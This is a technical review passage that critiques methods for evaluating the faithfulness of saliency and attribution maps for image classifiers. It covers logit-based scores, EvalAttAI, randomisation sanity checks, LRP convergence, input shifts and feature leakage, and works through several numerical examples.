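By the same reasoning, a rise in accuracy is evidence against a map, because a wrong prediction can become right only if the classifier switches away from the class the map was supposed to support. Adding deconvolution maps to the pneumonia X-rays raised AlexNet's accuracy from 62.8% to 63.6%. Tjoa and colleagues describe such gains as small improvements, some of which may be noise.

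Deconvolution's results varied most. It scored highest on the pneumonia X-rays and left ResNet34's accuracy there unchanged, but it reduced accuracy on the COVID-19 X-rays to about that of guessing among four classes. Many methods in the same family also fail the randomisation check, so a score of 80 is weak evidence that deconvolution's maps describe what the pneumonia classifier had learned.

### The gap between right and wrong predictions

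Tjoa and colleagues report as their main finding that images the classifier had labelled correctly tended to score higher than images it had labelled wrongly, although nothing in the procedure was designed to separate the two groups. They conclude that the maps contain information about whether a prediction is correct.

Most of the gap could come from how the score was calculated. Suppose adding a map moves the difference between two logits by 10 in favour of the predicted class. The score is 10 if the prediction is right, but −10 if it is wrong, because the same change then counts against the true class. Any edit that strengthens the classifier's predictions would therefore produce a gap, even if it strengthened right and wrong ones equally.

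With 1,000 classes, the gap should be smaller. If the map raises only the predicted class's logit by 10, the score is 10 for a right prediction and −10/999, or about −0.01, for a wrong one. Tjoa and colleagues found a smaller gap on ImageNet than on the X-rays, and they mention whether the predicted class matches the true one as a possible reason for the gaps. They still treat the gaps as evidence that heatmaps are informative.

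They suggest using the score to catch mistakes when people label new X-rays. But calculating the score requires a label, and anyone who has the label can compare it with the classifier's prediction without a map. A better experiment would score every image on its predicted class. If right and wrong predictions still had different scores, the maps might help identify errors on images without labels.

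ResNet34 identified every pneumonia case in the pneumonia test set, but only 75.7% of the images it labelled as pneumonia showed the disease. These figures imply that all its errors were on healthy chests, and that it mistook about 125 of the 234 for pneumonia. A difference in scores between right and wrong predictions on these images might therefore partly reflect a difference between X-rays of sick and healthy people.

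### Maps optimised for the score

Since existing methods scored poorly on ImageNet, Tjoa and colleagues also created maps specifically to raise the score. In this method, which they call generative augmentative explanation, the map is

h = tanh(w ∗ x)

where ∗ multiplies each pixel value by its own adjustable number in w, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. All the numbers in w start at 1, and an optimiser then adjusts them to reduce

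−s + 100 / mean[(h − x + ε)² / (x + ε)]

with ε = 0.0001. The first term rewards a higher score. The second becomes large when the map looks almost the same as the image. Without it, the optimiser tended to produce maps that people could not distinguish from the image, possibly because tiny changes across all the pixels were enough to alter the prediction. Tjoa and colleagues themselves compare this to an adversarial attack.

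They set a target of 48, above most scores of existing methods, and left out images the classifier had got wrong. Every image they tried reached the target. With ResNet34, most needed fewer than 50 steps, which took a few seconds on a small graphics card. AlexNet generally needed more, and some images took several hundred.

This success was to be expected, because the optimiser uses the classifier's own gradients to raise the number that measures success. It also doesn't depend on the label being true. Giving "planetarium" the weight of 1 for the example photograph of a sheepdog would probably produce a map that raises the planetarium score just as easily, since adversarial attacks routinely do this kind of thing. A high score therefore shows that adding the map can change the classifier's output, but not that the classifier used those pixels in the same way to recognise the dog.

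A useless map can also get a positive score. If the logits are proportional to the pixel values, adding an image to itself doubles every logit and widens the correct class's lead. Tjoa and colleagues give almost the same example and acknowledge that such a map explains nothing, since it is only a copy of the image. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly notes that tests that remove and restore pixels do not verify that the altered image produces its output through the same internal pathway as the original.

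The optimised maps mostly changed very bright or very dark areas, such as the sheepdog's white hair and the dark regions of a healthy chest X-ray. Tjoa and colleagues infer that the networks are more sensitive to changes at extreme intensities. But the formulas also favour these areas. At the start of optimisation, a small change to a pixel's number in w moves the map about 4.4 times as much where the pixel value is 0.9 as where it is 0.1. The term that keeps the map different from the image favours dark pixels instead, rewarding a difference of 0.1 about 90 times as much at a pixel value of 0.01 as at 0.9. The pattern may therefore come partly from the method rather than the classifier.

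Another of their examples, an X-ray of a patient in an unusual posture, is more useful. The optimised map showed heavy noise in the empty space beside the body, and they suspected that the classifier had learned to treat that space as a sign of pneumonia. The map alone can't confirm this, but filling or cropping the empty space and running the classifier again could test it.

*FAME* (2026) uses an adversarial attack to make attribution maps. It applies an iterative method, which its authors originally developed as an attack, to an image until the network's output changes, and interprets the resulting perturbation as the map. The paper reports that these maps highlight important regions as well as or better than those from competing methods. Adding such a map to the image reproduces the attack, so we would learn nothing new about the map from the logit check.

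### Adding a map repeatedly

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, add a map a to the image in steps:

x ← x + 0.1a

The map has no step number in their formula, so it apparently stays the same throughout. If so, ten steps add the whole map once. They record the classifier's accuracy after each step. They reason that a faithful map will change the most important pixels most, so a faster fall in accuracy means a more faithful map. They chose small shifts in pixel values because deleting pixels produces images unlike any the classifier has been trained on.

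The experiments used the CIFAR-10 photographs and three sets of small medical images of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Three networks were trained on each dataset: an ordinary ResNet18, a ResNet18 that saw noisy images during training, and a Bayesian version that tracks uncertainty about its weights through every layer. On CIFAR-10, their validation accuracies were 84%, 70% and 68% respectively.

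The six methods were the gradient map (called Vanilla Gradient), SmoothGrad, gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The baseline was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, added to the image in place of a map. Only Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently reduced accuracy more than the noise did.

The comparison with noise may not be fair, because the update rule doesn't adjust for the size of the map. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a noise map with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a length of about 13.9, and each step moves the image by about 1.4. A map of length 1 would move it by 0.1 per step. Unless the maps were rescaled beforehand, part of the difference between methods could come from how far each one moved the image.

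Grad-CAM ranked last in this test for all three networks on CIFAR-10. But Nielsen and colleagues computed it at the first convolutional layer, as Tjoa and colleagues did in their main experiments. People normally use the last convolutional layer, so the result is weak evidence about the Grad-CAM maps that most people see.

### The sign of the gradient

Nielsen and colleagues count a fall in accuracy as success. This is puzzling at first, because adding the gradient of the correct class's logit to an image should raise that logit, at least for small steps, so accuracy should hold steady or improve.

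The obvious explanation is that they used the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so raising the loss makes the correct class less probable. The earlier two-pixel classifier with the logit 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 shows the difference. For the image (0.5, 0.5), the logit is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If the positive class is correct, one step of 0.1 has these effects:

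| Map | Values | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient | (3, −2) | +1.30 |
| Absolute gradient | (3, 2) | +0.50 |
| Loss gradient | (−0.55, 0.36) | −0.24 |

After seven steps along the loss gradient, the logit falls below zero and the classifier gives the wrong answer. Adding either of the other maps makes it more confident in the right answer.

The paper doesn't make clear which gradient it used, or with which sign. It describes attribution scores as gradients of the logit or of the class probability, but also says that the pixel changes are meant to decrease these scores and that gradient-based methods come directly from the loss function. The name "Vanilla Gradient" is ambiguous too, since the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes it as a gradient of the loss, while the 2021 tutorial by members of the same group defines gradients in terms of class scores. The fall in accuracy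 fits the loss gradient best, but repeated steps along a logit gradient could also overshoot and lower accuracy.

This ambiguity could affect the main result. Nielsen and colleagues wrote their own code for Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad, the two methods that consistently beat random noise. They made the other four kinds of map with Captum, a software library that computes attributions for a chosen output. If their own code used the loss and Captum used the class score, adding the first two kinds of map would have lowered the correct class's score, while adding the other four would have raised it. Those four would then have done less damage than noise even if they described the classifier well. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

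Running the test with both x + 0.1a and x − 0.1a would help settle the question. If a map describes sensitivity, adding and subtracting it in small steps should move the output in opposite directions. If a map is meant to show only how important each pixel is, the tester could give its values random signs and compare the effect with that of noise of the same length.

### Why gradients come out on top

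If Nielsen and colleagues did use loss gradients, the two top methods, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad, had a built-in advantage. At small steps, no map of the same length raises the loss more than the loss gradient, which is what Vanilla Gradient computes. SmoothGrad often points in a similar direction. Gradient×input and Integrated Gradients multiply gradients by pixel values and by distances from a baseline, respectively, which changes their direction, and Guided Backpropagation discards part of the signal. The test therefore ranks maps largely by how closely they resemble the gradient.

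Nielsen and colleagues expected Vanilla Gradient to be the most faithful method because it uses the trained network without modification, and they recommend it as the primary method. That is good advice for someone who wants to know which small change to the pixels would affect the output most, but it follows from calculus without any experiment. The test is no reason to prefer the gradient for other purposes, such as dividing the output into contributions from each pixel.

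They also ran the two most common removal tests on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Deletion replaces pixels with the average colour, starting with those with the largest attributions, and should make accuracy fall quickly. Insertion starts with a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, which should make accuracy rise quickly. Both tests changed 5% of the pixels at a time, up to 45%. The table gives each method's rank for the ordinary, noise-trained and Bayesian networks, in that order.

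| Method | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 5, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Gradient×input | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 2, 1 | 6, 6, 5 | 4, 5, 5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4, 1, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 3, 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 6, 5, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 6 |

Deletion and insertion rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. The rank correlation between them, which would be 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71 for the three networks. Grad-CAM was the only method that did worse than random in deletion and the only one that did better than random in insertion. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that neither test is reliable, and blame the unfamiliar images that replacing pixels produces.

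Their own test ranked the methods more consistently, which they present as an advantage. But we would also expect consistent rankings from a test that measures similarity to the gradient, because the relationship between the methods' formulas is the same in every network. Consistency therefore can't show that the test measures faithfulness.

The experiment was also meant to test whether robust networks are easier to explain. Nielsen and colleagues found no general advantage, although the Bayesian network did best when they used Vanilla Gradient. To compare networks, they rescaled each accuracy curve so that the result for random noise was always 1. This can favour networks that resist noise. For example, if adding a map reduces two networks to 40% accuracy, while random noise leaves one at 60% and the other at 68%, the rescaled results are 0.67 and 0.59. The second network appears to have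 the more faithful map only because noise affects it less.

### Later versions of the test

The same group has since applied a similar idea to feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates some part of a network. Gathers, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *IntActEval*, start with random noise and repeatedly change it to increase the average activation of a network's last convolutional layer. The simplest of their five methods uses the update

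x ← x + ε ∂a/∂x

where a is now that activation. They run each method for 250 steps and score it by the area under the curve of the activation. They also normalise the changes, so that no method gains an advantage by taking larger steps.

The update has the same form as the one in EvalAttAI, but here a rise in the output counts as success. One would expect a rise from adding the gradient of an activation, which makes the falling accuracy in the earlier test look even more like the effect of a loss gradient.

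Gathers and colleagues tested seven networks trained on CIFAR-10. Plain gradient ascent scored highest on two, and gradient ascent with added noise scored highest on the other five. Methods that smooth the image, or shift and rotate it during the process, scored lower, although their images looked more natural. Again, the definition of the score nearly guarantees this result, since the plain method only raises the activation, while the smoothing methods give up some activation for appearance. Gathers and colleagues argue that the networks have learned to use noise as a feature in their decisions. The scores show that noisy patterns can activate the networks strongly, but not that the networks rely on such patterns in ordinary photographs.

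In the doctoral dissertation *Unifying Explainability and Machine Learning*, Nielsen (2025) still concludes that simpler attribution methods are reliably more faithful than complex ones. To the extent that this conclusion rests on adding maps to images, it has the same weakness, because that test favours the simplest method.

The more recent *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) uses the map only to choose which features of the image to change. It replaces them with values from an adversarial version of the same image and measures how much the classifier's performance drops. The map's values don't need a meaningful sign or scale, so the test suits methods that only rank pixels, but it cannot show whether those values point in a useful direction. It may also share a problem that Nielsen and colleagues saw in c-Eval, an older test that likewise applies an adversarial attack only to the pixels marked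 as important. Attacks are designed to change all the pixels together, so applying only the part that falls on a few pixels may have little effect even if those pixels matter.

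## Reading the result against the known weaknesses of saliency maps

Researchers have found faults in attribution maps by randomising networks, shifting their inputs and building tasks with known answers. Many of them use "saliency map" for any attribution map, signed or unsigned. Adding a map to an image can raise the logit even if the map has several of these faults. The logit and direction checks expose some of the faults only after a small change to the procedure, and they can't expose the others.

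### Maps that barely depend on the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network did no better than chance on new images. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change in both tests.

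Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same however many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Part of this result came from a bug in the code that kept these maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but their own experiments also found that Guided Backpropagation maps stay the same when only the last layer is random.

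A single logit check can miss this fault. Suppose a map h is the same whatever the last layer's weights w are. Adding εh to the image changes the logit by about εw·Jh, where J is the Jacobian of the features, and this change may well be positive for the trained w. The tester can expose the fault without retraining the network by replacing w with a random vector w′, recomputing the map and repeating the check. Since w′ and −w′ are equally likely and have opposite effects on the logit, the unchanging map passes about half the time. The gradient map becomes Jᵀw′ and raises the new logit by about ε‖Jᵀw′‖², so it passes every time. The chance that an unchanging map passes for all of 20 random vectors is about one in a million.

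The same substitution works for the direction check. With 2,000 features, the unchanging map's cosine with a random w′ is typically about 0.02 in size. Its cosine with the trained w could be much higher, even though the map doesn't depend on w. Training adjusts the features and w together, so any map that brightens the main object in a photograph may move the features towards that object's class.

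With gradient×input and Integrated Gradients, people could still make out the bird in the maps after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But with the signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both can happen because these methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose an image has the pixels (0, 0, 0.9, 0.8), a trained network has the slopes (1, −2, 3, −2) and a random one has the slopes (2, 1, −2, −3). Multiplying slopes by pixels gives (0, 0, 2.7, −1.6) for the trained network and (0, 0, −1.8, −2.4) for the random one. Both maps are zero at the black pixels and far from zero at the bright ones, but the third pixel changes sign.

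| | Gradient×input map | Absolute values | Change in the trained network's logit, divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (0, 0, 2.7, −1.6) | (0, 0, 2.7, 1.6) | 11.3 |
| Random network | (0, 0, −1.8, −2.4) | (0, 0, 1.8, 2.4) | −0.6 |

Both maps outline the bright half of the image when shown as heatmaps of absolute values. Adding each map to the image and checking the logit distinguishes them, because this check uses the signs, so the raw values are worth keeping. Another control would be to add a randomised network's map to the image. If that raises the trained network's logit as much as adding the trained network's own map does, the trained network's map depends little on training.

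Training on shuffled labels is harder to detect. A network that has memorised them still has a logit and a gradient, so its gradient map passes the logit check. Neither check can show whether the network learned anything that generalises to new images.

### Whether the task explains the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of a randomisation test depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and a random one may do so too. Their maps could therefore look alike even if the attribution method were perfect.

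They express this as a problem of confounding, in which a third factor influences both things being compared. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the experimenter uses. Their remedy is to compare the maps on several tasks t and average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)]

Here S is the map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image.

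They then designed tasks for which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell complete digits from incomplete ones. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In a third, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In these experiments, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained networks differed visibly from its maps for the random network.

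This disproves the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps are independent of the model, but not the finding that they can stay the same on ordinary photographs, where people mostly use them. Barring exact cancellation, Λ differs from zero if the maps differ on even one task, so one suitable task is enough for a method to pass. The comparison was also mainly with a completely random network, so it doesn't show that the last layer affects the map. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check, when done carefully, may be too weak to choose between methods. Sarpong and Commey similarly call randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient.

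The logit check compares the map with the classifier's actual response, so it doesn't matter whether a random network would produce a similar map. But the task can still affect the result, because if brightening a digit's strokes raises its logit, adding an edge detector's output probably will too. On simple images, the tester should therefore add an edge map and a copy of the image as controls, both scaled to the same length as the attribution map.

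### Why some maps are the same for every class

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, a faithful map for "cat" should differ from the one for "dog". Sixt and colleagues used one version of layer-wise relevance propagation to compute maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". After rescaling both maps to between 0 and 1, they found almost no difference between them. They trace this similarity to how the method passes relevance backwards.

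Relevance here means the share of the logit that each unit receives. In the version they tested, called the z⁺ rule, a unit receives relevance only in proportion to its positive contribution. Each layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices:

r₀ = Z₁ Z₂ ⋯ Zₙ rₙ

Suppose each layer has two units and every matrix is the same. Relevance that starts at unit 1 splits into 0.7 and 0.3, and relevance that starts at unit 2 splits into 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows how both change over several layers.

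| Layers passed | All relevance starts at unit 1 | All relevance starts at unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |
| 8 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) |

After eight layers, the starting point makes no visible difference. The columns of the first matrix can be drawn as arrows in the positive quadrant. Multiplying by another matrix without negative entries only produces mixtures of these arrows, which lie between them, so the range of possible directions shrinks with every layer.

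Sixt and colleagues prove that the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, meaning one that can be written as cγᵀ for two vectors c and γ. The proof requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any starting vector v gives

cγᵀv = (γ·v)c

The result always lies along c. The class affects only the number γ·v, which can change the map's scale or reverse its sign. Rescaling the map for display hides the change in scale.

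Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, a matrix with the columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) rotates every vector by the same angle, so two different starting vectors stay the same distance apart after any number of layers. But another version of relevance propagation still converged with its most common settings, even though it subtracts some negative relevance.

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on a small six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors and compared the resulting maps. For most of the modified methods, the cosine similarity between the maps reached at least 0.99. DeepLIFT was the exception, because its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

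The fault is hard to notice on common datasets because most of their images show only one object. The logit check can also miss it. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) for the cat logit and (1, 3) for the dog logit, and a method gives the map (2, 1) for both. Adding ε times this map raises the cat logit by 7ε and the dog logit by 5ε, so the map passes for both classes.

Measuring the difference between the cat and dog logits reveals the fault. Applying the map raises the cat logit by 2ε relative to the dog logit, so the map passes for "cat" and fails for "dog". The same map cannot pass for both, whatever the two gradients are. The corresponding reference in the direction check is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. The cosine with this difference would have to be positive for one class's map and negative for the other's.

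This test works only if the two maps have the same sign. Under the z⁺ rule, a negative logit reverses the sign of the whole map, so two maps can differ only in sign and both pass. The tester should therefore also compare the maps directly by their cosine similarity and treat a value near −1 or 1 as a warning.

### Information used by the network

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a different explanation for four of these methods, including Guided Backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. They argue that these maps show the information in the image that the network uses, and that people are wrong to read the values as scores for the pixels.

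The argument starts with a layer of ReLU units with random weights. A unit is active only if its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the image's direction. In an example with two pixels and eight weight vectors of equal length spread evenly around a circle, four are active, at 22.5 and 67.5 degrees on either side of the image's direction, and their sum points in that direction. The ordinary gradient multiplies each active vector by a signal from the layer above, which may be negative, and adds the results. If the signal is 1 for the two vectors on the left and −1 for the two on the right, the sum is at right angles to the image.

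The modified methods discard negative terms, which in this example leaves the two vectors on the left. Their sum is 45 degrees from the image instead of 90. With many units and random signals, the remaining vectors are spread over both sides of the image's direction, so their sum points close to it. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer of many units whose weights are equally likely to point in any direction. They also argue that the effect builds up from layer to layer.

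New random weights have no preferred direction either, so on this account the map should survive randomisation. Zheng and colleagues compared randomising the top layers with setting most of their weights to zero, and zeroing changed the maps much more. They count this against the rank-1 explanation, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers matters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because zeroing nearly all the weights can produce zero columns or columns at right angles, which Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes. Zheng and colleagues make a stronger point about Guided Backpropagation, which has no chain of non-negative matrices and so isn't covered by the theorem. Sixt and colleagues also treat Guided Backpropagation as a separate kind of failure.

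Training does affect these maps. In VGG-16, the maps from random weights resembled the whole photograph, while those from trained weights lost the background leaves and branches but kept the bird's edges. This fits the idea that the maps show what reaches the higher layers. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why the network chose one class over another.

A map that resembles the image is a problem for the logit check. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the logit equals the gradient multiplied by the image:

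f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

Adding ε times the image to itself therefore changes the logit by εf(x), so a plain copy of the photograph, used as the map, passes for every class with a positive logit. If the method reverses the sign for negative logits, the copy passes for those too. The direction check has a similar weakness, because in such a network the edit moves the features along z, which has a positive cosine with w whenever the logit is positive. A map should at least do better on these checks than a copy of the photograph.

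Zheng and colleagues also ran the maps through a classifier, but they replaced the image with the map instead of adding the map to it. They rescaled each Guided Backpropagation map to the image's brightness range and compared the products of the last layer's features and weights for the map with those for the original. In a ResNet18 with 92.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the results formed two groups, and the classifier was right more often on images whose maps reproduced its original decision. Replacing the image suits their reading better than adding the map does, because it tests whether the information in the map is sufficient. But an exact copy of the image would also get a perfect score on this test.

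### The conflict over Deconvolution

Deconvolution fails in Sixt and colleagues' experiments. (Sarpong and Commey's survey credits this finding to Adebayo and colleagues, but Sixt and colleagues note that the earlier paper reported a failure only for Guided Backpropagation.) Yet Tjoa and colleagues call Deconvolution the best method for their pneumonia X-rays, where adding its maps produced scores above 80. It seems odd that a map largely independent of the later layers does so well at changing their output.

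The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. The randomisation experiment tests whether the map depends on the weights. The score depends on how the classifier responds to the map, regardless of how the map was produced. If brightening the lungs raises the pneumonia logit, any method that brightens them will score well on images of sick patients.

Copying of the input image may partly explain the result. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution seem to recover part of the input. Tjoa and colleagues acknowledge that adding a copy of the image can alone raise the score.

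But copying alone can hardly explain a score of 80. In a ReLU network without bias terms, adding a full copy of the image to itself only doubles the logit difference, which would therefore have to be about 80 already. The scaling of the maps probably matters too, since dividing by the largest value favours dense maps.

Three controls, each scaled to the same length as the original map, would help to settle the question: a copy of the X-ray, the Deconvolution map for the other class, and the Deconvolution map from the same network with a random last layer. If they raise the score about as much as the original does, we can learn little about the classifier's decision from the high score. A map that ignores the last layer may also help one classifier and harm another by chance, which would fit Deconvolution's much worse result on the COVID-19 X-rays.

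### Shifting the input

Two classifiers can give the same output for every photograph and still receive different maps from the same method. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant m to every image and adjusted the constant terms in the first layer to compensate. If a unit originally computed w·x + b, where w is now that unit's own weights, the new constant is b − w·m:

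w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Every later value in the network is therefore the same, and so is the gradient. In the experiment, one network received MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks, but the maps from gradient×input and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero differed.

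Integrated Gradients with a black baseline did not change, because black shifts along with the image and the difference between them stays the same. This protects only against a uniform shift, and when Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern of checkered boxes instead, the boxes appeared in the maps. They also designed a shift to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. For gradient×input, the shift m needed at each pixel satisfies g(x + m) = s, where g is the slope, x the pixel's value and s the desired attribution. So m = s/g − x wherever the slope isn't zero.

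A two-pixel classifier illustrates the logit check. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and x = (0.2, 0.9), so the logit is 1.5. Shifting both pixels by −1 gives (−0.8, −0.1), and the compensated classifier 3x₁ + x₂ + 4 gives the same logit. The direction check uses the pixels' brightness above black as features, which the shift doesn't change.

| Pixel values | Gradient×input map | Logit change divided by ε | Cosine with w |
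|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0.6, 0.9) | 2.7 | 0.79 |
| −1 to 0 | (−2.4, −0.1) | −7.3 | −0.96 |

The method passes both checks with one encoding and fails both with the other, and a tester who uses only one encoding cannot notice this. Repeating the checks with a second encoding requires changing only the first layer's constants, without retraining the model.

Whether the shift reveals a fault depends on how one reads the map. If the values are contributions relative to a baseline, moving the baseline should change them. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on a baseline as a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. If the values are instead read as sensitivities, the change is a fault, because both networks have the same sensitivity to each pixel.

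### Adding the same function to every logit

The gradient map avoids the problem with shifts, but not the one that *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* describes, in which every logit gains the same function g of the image. The factor exp(g) cancels out of the probabilities:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Every logit's gradient still changes by ∇g.

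Suppose a two-class classifier has logits f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = x₂. Adding 5x₂ to both gives 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 6x₂. The table shows the effect of adding ε times various maps to the image.

| Classifier | Map added | Change in first logit | Change in difference between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gradient of first logit, (2, 0) | 4ε | 4ε |
| With 5x₂ added | Gradient of first logit, (2, 5) | 29ε | −ε |
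| Original | Gradient of difference, (2, −1) | 4ε | 5ε |
| With 5x₂ added | Gradient of difference, (2, −1) | −ε | 5ε |

In the second row, the map passes the single-logit check by a wide margin while making its class less probable. In the last row, a map that makes the class more probable fails the same check. The difference between the logits behaves consistently because g cancels out of it:

(f₁ + g) − (f₂ + g) = f₁ − f₂

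With two classes, the remedy is to compute the map from the difference in class scores, f₁ − f₂, and measure the change in that same difference. The negative gradient of the loss for the first class would also work, since the loss gradient equals −(1 − p₁)∇(f₁ − f₂). The direction check should likewise use w₁ − w₂.

With more than two classes, a difference between two logits answers only why the classifier prefers one class to one other. To compare a class k with all the rest, the tester can use the log-odds:

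log(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)) = fₖ − log Σⱼ≠ₖ exp(fⱼ)

The added function cancels here too. The log-odds rise exactly when the probability rises, but they don't level off when the classifier is confident.

Srinivas and Fleuret, who wrote the paper, also note that a single logit can be treated as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, a measure of how typical an image is of a class. A change in the logit then shows how much more typical the edited image is, by the network's measure. An edit could make a photograph more typical of both cats and dogs without helping to tell them apart. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead of logits in tests that delete pixels, and the same reasoning applies to adding a map to the image.

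Their experiments support a connection between this density and how maps look. Training a network so that its implied density better matched the real images made its gradients more structured, and worsening the match made them less structured. On CIFAR-100, training for a better match lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. A clear outline of an animal in a gradient map may therefore partly reflect what the network has learned about typical images, rather than what it uses to choose between classes.

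### Features missing from the image

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that helped the network recognise the object. They made two versions of each dataset, one with only the largest-gradient pixels and one with only the smallest, then trained a new network on each version and compared accuracies. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever the versions kept less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, as expected.

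New networks may rely on different pixels from the original one, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, but their gradient maps highlighted both blocks.

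This seems to happen because the digit appears in the other position in other images. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the top block. They use the term feature leakage for cases where a map for one image also shows where useful features appear in other images. They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task with a very wide network. In that setting, the gradient is equally large in every position where the signal could appear and zero where it never does. Adversarial training largely removed the leakage in their experiments.

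Both checks favour this. Suppose an image has ten values, all zero except for the signal, which is a 1 or −1 in one of the first five positions. The sign of the classifier f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ gives the correct label for every image. For an image with a 1 in the third position, the gradient map has a 1 in each of the first five positions, while gradient×input has a 1 only in the third.

| Map | Positions highlighted | Logit rise per unit of length | Cosine with w, if the features are the pixels |
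|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | First five | 2.24 | 1 |
| Gradient×input | Third only | 1 | 0.45 |

Gradient×input is the better map for showing where the signal is in this image. But the gradient map does better on both checks because adding a signal in the empty positions would raise the logit. The ideal counterfactual, which moves along w, also fills all five positions. Both checks test for changes that would raise the score, which can include adding things that aren't in the image.

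### Logical tasks with a known answer

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, used even simpler inputs, short lists of numbers instead of images. Logical rules such as AND (all the inputs in a group must be true) and OR (at least one must be) determined the correct output, and inputs not used in the rules had no effect on it. They could therefore work out which inputs were necessary in each case and count how often a necessary input received a lower saliency value than an irrelevant one.

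They compared 14 methods, including Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution and Grad-CAM, on 21 datasets, and mainly considered networks with perfect accuracy. In their earlier study, no method had captured all the necessary information in every situation. In the new experiments, many methods had more trouble when several inputs were necessary together than when any one of them was enough. The methods may not be the only cause, however. On the smaller datasets, random forests, a different kind of model, also gave irrelevant inputs fairly high importance scores.

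The basic logit check would miss a high value on an irrelevant input. Suppose the true slopes are (2, 1, 0) and the map is (2, 1, 5). Adding ε times the map raises the logit by 5ε, so the map passes, even though its largest value is on an input that has no effect on the logit. The stricter check catches the error because it treats the map's values as slopes. The predicted rise is then ε(4 + 1 + 25) = 30ε, six times the actual rise.

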